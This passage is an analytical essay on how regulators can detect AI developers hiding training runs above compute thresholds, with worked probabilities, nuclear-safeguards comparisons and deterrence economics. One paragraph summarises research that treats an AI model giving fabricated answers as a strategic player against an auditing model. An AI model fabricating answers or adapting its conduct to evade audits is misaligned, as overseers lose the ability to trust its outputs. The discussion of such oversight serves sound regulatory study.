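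A benchmark estimate may be as useful as a second chip count even though it is cruder, because benchmark scores do not depend on utilisation. An independent benchmark estimate with a fivefold band, properly weighted, would improve the first chip count about as much as the second chip count does. But using ten benchmarks does not give ten independent estimates, since most of them will overestimate the compute of an efficiently trained model. Errors also carry over when one estimate is calculated from another. For example, calculating Inflection-2.5's compute as 40% of GPT-4's repeats any error in the GPT-4 figure.

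### The chain from violation to proof

A good estimate is useless if the regulator never makes one for the run in question. The chance of catching a violation is a product:

P(caught) = P(site known) × P(run audited) × P(run flagged) × P(violation confirmed)

Each probability assumes that the steps before it succeeded. Suppose the regulator knows 90% of the relevant sites, audits half of the runs at them and flags 27% of the twofold violations it audits. The chance that it flags such a violation is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.27, or about 12%. If follow-up confirms 80% of correct flags, the regulator catches just under 10% of these violations.

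| Change | Calculation | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.27 | 12% |
| Find every site | 1 × 0.5 × 0.27 | 14% |
| Add a second, independent estimate | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.43 | 19% |
| Audit every run at known sites | 0.9 × 1 × 0.27 | 24% |
| Obtain honest records accurate to 30% | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.997 | 45% |
| Audit every run with such records | 0.9 × 1 × 0.997 | 90% |

The lowest probability has the most room to improve, so in this example the regulator should first try to get better records. After that, the share of runs it audits becomes the main limit. Searching for more sites would add almost nothing at first, although it is the only way to get past 90%. The regulator should also consider cost, since a request for records may be cheaper than a satellite survey.

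The calculation assumes that violators don't adapt to the audits, but a company that knows how the regulator works can choose where to break the rule. Baker and colleagues therefore argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the overall detection probability is roughly that of the route least likely to be detected. If the regulator would catch 45% of under-reported runs at known sites but only 10% of runs at hidden ones, a company that cares only about avoiding detection will use a hidden site. Raising the 45% to 90% would not make that company more likely to be caught. In practice, a hidden site costs more and involves more people, which may lead some violators to under-report runs at known sites despite the higher risk of detection.

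A company could also split a violation by doing part of the run at a declared site and part at a hidden one, with each part too small to attract attention. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit for each separate check, for example half the overall limit.

### A cheap screen, then records

In a two-stage audit, the regulator uses cheap public estimates only to decide whom to ask for records, and bases any accusation on the records. The cut-off for requesting records can then be low, because a false alarm at that stage leads to an inquiry rather than a fine.

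The table applies this to the earlier example of 400 runs, 20 of them violations. The records are unfalsified and accurate to 30%, and the regulator accuses a company if the records show more than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Procedure | Requests for records | Violators accused (of 20) | Compliant developers accused (of 380) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public estimate only, cut-off 3 × 10^25 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Screen at 10^25, then records | 74 | 17 | 0 |
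| Screen at 5 × 10^24, then records | 210 | 20 | 0 |

The middle procedure is probably the best of the three for a small office. The lowest screen catches three more violators but requires another 136 inquiries, nearly all to companies that complied.

The weak point is that the records come from the company under suspicion. If 40% of violators could produce false records that passed inspection, the middle procedure would catch about 10 violators instead of 17. The second stage therefore needs evidence that the developer does not control, such as a cloud company's usage data. This evidence also needs to replace the assumptions used in the screen, because if the regulator still has to guess utilisation after reading the records, the same wrong guess can produce a false alarm at both stages.

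Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence from least to most severe: a request for clarification and a focused investigation of the suspicious site or team, then more intrusive access, then a temporary shutdown of the chips in extreme cases, and finally partial penalties. They expect the burden of a focused investigation to encourage companies to keep their accounts in order. They intend partial penalties to deter companies from committing many ambiguous violations that together amount to a serious one.

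### Auditing again

If one audit catches a violation with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent audits catches it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Four audits that each catch 27% of violations would together catch 72%. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so four audits that each have a 5% false-alarm rate would flag an innocent developer at least once about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95^4 = 0.185).

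The regulator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate of each of the four audits to about 1.3% to keep the combined rate at 5%. With threefold bands, this means raising the cut-off from 3 to 4.4 times the threshold, and the four audits together would then detect 39% of twofold violations. Averaging the four estimates detects 67% with the same 5% false-alarm rate. A regulator with several estimates of one run should therefore combine them before reaching a verdict.

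All of this assumes that the errors are new each time, but often they are not. A regulator that doesn't know about a site this year may still not know about it next year. Suppose a regulator goes through the earlier chain four times, with a new random choice of runs but the same sites and the same estimating error each time. The chance of a flag rises from 12% to 23%, and further audits could never raise it above 24%. If the estimating error were also new each time, the chance would reach 40% after four audits.

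If an audit method has a constant bias, repeating the audit doesn't help and can make errors more likely. The method described earlier, whose estimates are typically three times too high, flags a compliant run at half the threshold 73% of the time. Averaging four estimates raises that to 89%, and averaging sixteen raises it to 99%, because averaging removes the random error that sometimes brought an estimate below the threshold. A constant bias can also make repeated audits miss the same runs. In the simulated power-meter tests, nearly all the disguised runs that escaped detection for a day would have escaped for a month.

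### Sampling chips at random

A regulator can make some errors independent by choosing at random what to inspect. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring system based on this idea. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how they had produced those weights. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips and ask the developer to explain the snapshots they found.

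The mathematics is that of repeated audits, with chips in place of audits. If a share f of the chips took part in a hidden run and inspectors check s chips, the chance that they check at least one chip from the run is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^s

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and secretly trains a model on 2,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 290 days to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would need to check 114 chips to have a 90% chance of finding one that took part, provided the logs of all 2,000 still contain a snapshot from the run. If only half of those logs do, inspectors would need to check 230. The number of chips to check depends on the share of chips in the run and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. For a run on 0.1% of the chips, inspectors would need to check about 2,300.

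Training faster on more chips does not help the company much in hiding a run. If inspectors check ten chips a month and each log covers the whole month, they have a 91% chance of finding a run that uses 2,000 chips for a year. If the company does the same work on 24,000 chips in one month, the chance rises to 94%.

Shavit also aims for 90% detection, and the paper's sampling rates correspond to a year-long run with checks every 30 days. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, not those slightly over it.

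The larger difficulty is that the logging system is only a proposal. Inspectors would have to trust the software on chips that the developer controls, and Baker and colleagues consider securing such features an unsolved problem. A way of deleting snapshots from one chip would probably work on all of them, so inspectors could sample chips at random and still find nothing. The regulator also needs a list of chips to sample from, so Shavit proposes monitoring the chip supply chain to prevent anyone from collecting a large number of untracked chips.

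Inspectors can sample the training work as well as the chips. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and an inspector can repeat the segment of training between two copies to see whether it gives the same result. Checking a random sample of segments works well if the developer has falsified much of the record, but some frauds affect very few segments. Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing", in which a developer presents pieces of different runs as one continuous run. If there are 10,000 segments and the only false one is where two runs join, checking 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. They recommend instead applying a test that takes little compute to every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

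### Accounting for every chip-hour

A regulator can ask whether a company had enough spare capacity for a hidden training run, instead of estimating the size of one run. The company declares everything its chips did, the regulator checks the declarations, and the two sides add up the chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart say the aim is to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. This approach covers undeclared runs at known sites, which an audit of declared models would miss.

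A company with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At 50% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million of them, or 6.4%. To rule out a hidden run of that size, the company must account for about 94% of its chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, it would have to account for 99.4%, so companies with more chips need more precise accounts.

Recording that a chip was busy for an hour is fairly easy. It is harder to decide how many hours the declared work should have taken. One method that Baker and colleagues propose uses the hardware formula in reverse:

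chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

A wrong assumption about utilisation can make an honest company look like a possible violator or hide a real violation. If the regulator assumes 50% and an honest company with 10,000 chips achieved 40%, the company can account for only 80% of its chip-hours. The remaining 17.5 million would be enough for a hidden run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the assumed rate. If the regulator assumes 40% and the company secretly achieves 50%, it can finish its declared work in 80% of the time and use the rest for a hidden run of the same size.

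Baker and colleagues prefer to assume a high utilisation, which makes it harder to hide work but causes false alarms. To limit these, they suggest estimating the best rate achievable in practice and helping less efficient companies reach it, possibly with compensation. Their other two methods use sensors on the chips. One estimates the total number of operations from power use and caps how many a company may attribute to recomputation. The other checks whether each hour's physical measurements match the declared work. This check could also support the utilisation method, because a new technique that raises utilisation might change a chip's power pattern.

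A company can also cheat by exaggerating its legitimate work. It could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit programs full of pointless operations that it never performed. The regulator would have to look for near-duplicate jobs and examine the code. Baker and colleagues consider pointless operations especially difficult to detect. They conclude that accounting with external sensors suits situations where a small undeclared share of computing is not a major concern. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, an undeclared share of 0.6% already matters for a company with 100,000 chips.

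### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long relied on this kind of accounting. Its central quantity is "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and then measures 117 kg, its MUF is 3 kg. The 3 kg could be due to theft or measurement error.

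The IAEA aimed to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a month (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). Its guidelines called for a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that the advisers who proposed the numbers in 1977 offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

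The smallest loss that inspectors can detect at a plant with 95% probability, given a 5% false alarm rate, is 3.29 standard deviations of the measurement error. This is the sum of 1.645 standard deviations to limit false alarms and another 1.645 to reach the required probability of detection. The k² rule for compute audits comes from the same arithmetic.

Large plants could not meet the goal of detecting a loss of 8 kg. Lyman, a critic of the agency's safeguards, cites a 1990 estimate for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. With a measurement uncertainty of 1% and one stocktaking a year, the smallest reliably detectable loss was 246 kg, more than 30 times the goal. At that accuracy and a 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors would have detected an 8 kg loss only about 6% of the time. A company with very many chips poses the same problem, because a small percentage error in its accounts can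 be larger than a violation.

A discrepancy in the accounts can raise an alarm that nobody can confirm or dismiss for years, as happened at a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai. Plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and the instrument that measured it had biases that contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the powder directly, but the operator resisted until the discrepancy became public. Cleaning and replacing the equipment cost $100 million and took until late 1996, when the operator reported a MUF of less than 10 kg.

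Accounts also contain no information about places that inspectors don't know exist. The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the early 1990s and later began looking beyond declared facilities, as Listner, Canty and colleagues recount in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*.

Plutonium is easier to measure than training compute. Nuclear Engineering International gives an uncertainty of 1 to 10% for instruments that leave the material intact and 0.1 to 1% for laboratory analysis, while a compute estimate from public clues may be off by a factor of 3. Inspectors can also remeasure some of the plutonium and compare the results with the operator's figures to guard against falsified accounts, as *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* describes. A training run's operations can't be measured again after the run ends, so an inspector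 can only repeat some of the work, and only if the developer saved the necessary data.

Chips are easier to compare with nuclear material than operations are. According to the Department of Energy, MUF should be zero for countable items, and any other result indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake. Measurement error therefore would not explain 500 chips missing from a data centre.

A shortfall would also prove less in a compute audit than in nuclear accounting. Eight kilograms of missing plutonium is serious whether it was taken in one theft or many. But 5.6 million missing chip-hours could have gone to one model above the European threshold or to a thousand small experiments that broke no rule, and auditors could not tell which from the total.

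## How the detection rate affects a developer's incentive to comply

An audit can prevent violations as well as find them, because a developer that expects to be caught may decide to obey the law. Missed violations weaken this deterrent, and so do false alarms, because a developer gains less by obeying the law if it may be accused anyway.

### Weighing the gain against the expected fine

The usual starting point is a model by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this becomes a simple condition. The company complies if:

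p × F > g

Here p is the chance that a violation leads to a fine, F is the fine and g is the gain from violating. For a compute threshold, g includes the money the developer saves by avoiding evaluations, reports and security measures. If p is 25% and F is €300 million, a violation costs €75 million on average, so the developer complies if it would gain less than that.

The expected penalty can be tiny even where enforcement is routine. In 1995 the US tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns, and the usual penalty was 20% of the unpaid tax. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) calculate that each dollar of underpaid tax therefore cost the taxpayer about two cents on average.

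Under Becker's condition, doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect as doubling the fine. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance of conviction mattered more, but that no prominent theory explained why. European law caps the fine at 3% of turnover for all but small companies. Once the fine reaches that cap, the regulator can strengthen this deterrent only by improving detection.

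### Fines on innocent developers

Becker's condition assumes that a company that obeys the law never pays. Let a be the chance that the regulator fines a compliant developer. A violator then ends up with g − pF on average and a complier with −aF, so compliance pays only if:

(p − a) × F > g

Polinsky and Shavell derive this condition in slightly different notation, and credit Ivan Png with first emphasising, in 1986, that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. If p and a are equal, no fine deters anyone, because a company is as likely to be fined if it complies as if it doesn't. For example, a regulator that decided by tossing a coin would catch half of all violators but deter none of them, because it would also fine half of all compliant companies.

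False alarms weaken deterrence when a developer's legal alternative to hiding a run above the threshold is a smaller run below it. If the alternative is to declare the same run, the developer can't be accused of hiding it, so a is zero and Becker's original condition applies.

### A €300 million fine and a threefold error band

Suppose a developer will either hide a training run at twice the European threshold or comply by training at half of it. The regulator's estimates have a threefold error band, and it fines every developer it flags. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. The table uses the error model from the earlier section on verdicts.

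| Cut-off (FLOP) | Violator fined (p) | Complier fined (a) | p − a | Fine needed | Largest gain a €300 million fine can offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 98% | 50% | 0.48 | 2.1 times the gain | €144 million |
| 10^25 | 85% | 15% | 0.70 | 1.4 times the gain | €210 million |
| 2.6 × 10^25 | 35% | 0.7% | 0.34 | 2.9 times the gain | €102 million |
| 3 × 10^25 | 27% | 0.4% | 0.27 | 3.7 times the gain | €80 million |

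The lowest cut-off catches nearly every violator but deters less than a cut-off at the threshold, because it also punishes half of compliant developers. The cut-off in the last row protects compliant developers the most, but it deters violations more than 60% less than a cut-off at the threshold.

The cut-off that deters most does not depend on the base rate of violations, since each developer compares only its own two options. The cut-off of 2.6 × 10^25, which minimised the harm from mistakes when both kinds were equally bad, did depend on it. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* draws a similar distinction for courts. It argues that the common-law standard of proof does not minimise errors but may give people the strongest incentive to behave well, while the higher standard in civil-law countries gives more weight to avoiding errors.

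Maximizing deterrence is a poor reason to fine 15% of compliant developers. Polinsky and Shavell point out that innocent people often far outnumber violators, and that the chance of wrongful punishment is a reason to lower fines if innocent people are risk-averse.

Asking for records before imposing a fine, as in the two-stage audit described earlier, is a better solution. If the records settle every case correctly, a falls to zero while p stays at 85%, and the same fine offsets gains of up to €255 million. Limited coverage weakens the incentive to comply because p and a both shrink in proportion to the share of runs audited. If the regulator audits only 45% of runs, the largest gain the fine offsets falls from the €210 million in the table to about €95 million.

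Deterrence is much weaker for small violations. If the cut-off for a flag is set at the threshold, a developer has a 56% chance of being flagged for a hidden run at 110% of the threshold and a 44% chance for a legal run at 90%. The hidden run raises the chance of a flag by only 12 percentage points, so the fine would have to be more than eight times the gain to deter it.

The same uncertainty can make honest companies too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell cite Craswell and Calfee's 1986 finding that people may take more care than the law requires, to reduce the risk that a court wrongly finds them at fault. A company that shrinks its training run from 90% to 50% of the threshold lowers its chance of a false alarm from 44% to 15%. If every false alarm cost €300 million, the smaller run would save the company almost €90 million on average, perhaps enough to make it train a smaller model than the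 law allows.

### When the regulator also chooses

So far, we have assumed that the chance of an audit does not depend on what the developer does. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this assumption the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", because Crusoe behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. For example, police and drivers respond to each other. If the police patrol, drivers slow down. The police then have little reason to patrol, so they stop, and drivers speed up again. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium the police patrol some of the time and drivers speed some of the time, each at a rate that leaves the other side with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

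This is the inspection game. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, give a simple version, which applies to a compute audit as follows. An audit costs the regulator k, catching a violation is worth r to it, and audits are never wrong. Then:

share of developers that violate = k ÷ r

share of runs audited = g ÷ F

The fine appears only in the second formula, so doubling it halves the number of audits and leaves the violation rate unchanged. Tsebelis finds the same effect when people are rewarded for obeying the law. In the compute case, making the legal duties cheaper to meet would reduce audits but not violations.

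Adding measurement error changes both formulas. Let p and a now be the chances of a fine for a run that the regulator audits, and let m be the cost to the regulator of a false alarm. The same reasoning gives:

share of developers that violate = (k + am) ÷ (pr + am)

share of runs audited = g ÷ ((p − a) × F)

The next table uses invented values. An audit costs €1 million, catching a violation is worth €10 million to the regulator, and a false alarm costs the regulator €2 million. A violator gains €60 million, and the fine is €300 million unless stated otherwise.

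| Audit method | Runs audited | Developers that violate |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Never wrong, fine doubled | 10% | 10% |
| Threefold error band, cut-off at 10^25 | 29% | 15% |
| Threefold error band, cut-off at 3 × 10^25 | 75% | 37% |

In this model, a larger fine cannot make up for poor measurement. Better estimates reduce violations because they make each audit more worthwhile for the regulator.

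The result depends on the regulator being free to change its audit rate. If it announces a rate and keeps to it, developers respond to that rate, and a higher fine deters them as in Becker's model. The EU's AI Office may be close to this case for now, since its small staff probably limits its audits more than strategy does. Changing the payoffs can also change the result. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds Tsebelis's game using findings mainly from British studies, concludes that harsher punishment may reduce offending, but less reliably than incentives to obey the law.

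### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction on 196 people in Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in groups of four. In each group, two people could steal from each other, and each of them had an inspector. A thief gained 5 points from a theft. An inspector lost 5 points for each inspection and earned 10 for exposing a theft. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

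The theory predicts that raising the punishment leaves the theft rate at 50% and cuts inspections from 83% to 20%. Inspections did fall, but by less than predicted. Thefts also fell, and the effect on them was stronger than the effect on inspections. The pattern was the same whether the heavy punishment came first or second.

When the punishment for theft was heavy, inspectors in Rauhut and Junker's experiment kept checking more often than the theory predicts, and thieves responded by stealing less. Their explanation is that people do not fully work out what their opponents will do. The result is good evidence that higher fines can deter even when inspectors are free to check less, but it is weaker evidence about AI developers, which have lawyers to study the regulator's incentives and far more at stake than a few euros.

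### Models of AI regulation

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a race between companies to build AI systems while government-licensed private auditors check them. A company can skip safety work to move faster, at some risk of disaster. A thorough auditor catches such a company with a certain probability and slows it to half the speed of a safe company. Companies and auditors gradually copy whichever of their peers do best.

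A detection rate of about 60% brought the companies' choices closest to what was best for society. At lower rates, too many companies cut corners. At higher rates, companies also became careful when the risk was low and society would have preferred speed. Bova and colleagues call this over-regulation.

The 60% figure is not a sensible target for compute audits because it depends on the assumed penalty and on how losses to people outside the industry are counted. Bova and colleagues accept higher detection rates if a disaster would greatly harm outsiders. They also assume that auditors never accuse a safe company. In their model, over-regulation means punishing companies that did cut corners, when society would have preferred to allow it. In a compute audit, legislators have already decided which training runs carry duties, so the comparable mistake would be setting the threshold badly.

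Bova and colleagues find that if the government pays auditors only for violations caught, auditors stop investing in detection once companies comply, and companies then start violating the rules again. This is the cycle of the inspection game. They recommend paying auditors for every audit unless the auditor turns out to have missed a violation, which requires some independent way to discover misses. By the same logic, judging the AI Office by the number of fines it imposes would be a mistake, because successful deterrence reduces that number.

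In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the inspection game to AI models instead of companies. One model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. In their equilibrium, misbehaviour becomes more common as the auditor loses more from each false alarm, as in the formula above. They find that the two models do not naturally settle at this equilibrium, so they keep adjusting the rewards during training. In programming tests, this reduced fabricated answers by up to 52%.

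A regulator could instead make companies prove that they comply. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), a company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on noisy evidence about its product. The regulator designs the licences so that compliant companies can expect a profit and violators cannot expect to recover the fee. In the simplest version, every company that passes a test gets the same licence. Violators stay out if their chance of passing is no more than the fee divided by the value of the licence. With a fee of 15 and a maximum licence value of 250, as in one of the experiments, that limit is 6%.

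A compute regulator could use such a licence to exempt companies from the duties for large models. With a threefold error band, it would have to reject every estimate above about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to keep the pass rate for runs over the European threshold below 6%. A company at half the threshold would then pass 30% of the time. It would still apply for the licence, because a 30% chance of gaining 250 is worth about 75, five times the fee. But 70% of such companies would pay the fee and get nothing, which courts might not accept.

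Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect scheme of this kind, which keeps out every violator and admits every compliant company, exists only if mixing non-compliant products can never produce evidence that looks compliant. Otherwise a company could pass by alternating at random between two models that would each fail alone. Lists of separate requirements often allow this, but a limit on an average does not. A single compute threshold applied to the average of unbiased estimates should therefore be safe, although estimates from benchmark scores are biased.

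### Reputation, market access and whistleblowers

A fine may be the smallest of a developer's losses when it is caught, since customers and investors may leave and the regulator may restrict sales of the model. Without these other losses, New York's law would deter very little, because a developer that gained more than $1 million from a first violation would still profit after paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

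If violators and wrongly accused developers both suffer an additional loss L, the condition becomes:

(p − a) × (F + L) > g

Suppose the company with €10 billion in turnover would lose another €1 billion. Even with the cut-off at 3 × 10^25, the threat would then offset gains of up to about €350 million, instead of €80 million. Large losses of this kind can therefore make up for a low detection rate, but not for an audit that flags innocent and guilty developers equally often, since p − a would still be zero.

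Reputational damage also makes false alarms harder to correct, because a company may lose customers as soon as an accusation becomes public, even if its records later show that it complied. The regulator can avoid much of this harm, and keep more of the deterrent effect, by keeping requests for records confidential until it has checked the answers.

The threat of exclusion from a market deters a developer less if the regulator is unlikely to carry it out. Bova and colleagues think a complete ban is implausible where a company is already well established. They give the example of Microsoft, which faced legal action over anti-competitive behaviour but still operates in the same markets. If exclusion would cost a developer €5 billion but the regulator would impose it in only 5% of proven cases, the threat adds €250 million to the expected penalty for a proven violation, slightly less than the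 fine.

Whistleblowers increase the chance of detection rather than the developer's loss if caught. Polinsky and Shavell explain that private lawsuits work well when victims know who harmed them, as in a broken contract. A hidden training run has no such victim, but some of the developer's employees know about it. If there is a 30% chance that one of them reports it, independently of an audit that detects 27% of violations, the overall chance of detection is 49%, by the same calculation as for repeated audits. Employees of an honest company have little to report, so *a* should hardly change. The fine needed for deterrence would fall from 3.7 to about 2.1 times the gain. For a run at a site the regulator doesn't know about, *p* is zero, so the only deterrent is the 30% chance that an employee reports it.

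Even a small willingness to report can matter when many people know about a run. If 50 employees know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 39%. In practice, their decisions are less independent, because the same contracts, pay and loyalties may keep all of them silent. A company can also reduce the chance of a report by limiting how many people know what a run is for.

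Rewards might encourage more reports, but Polinsky and Shavell warn that a reward open to everyone can lead too many people to look for violators. Employees can also complain within their company, but *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) notes that companies have an incentive to keep misconduct under their own control and play it down, even when the law requires them to disclose it. A report that never leaves the company does not increase the regulator's chance of detecting the run.
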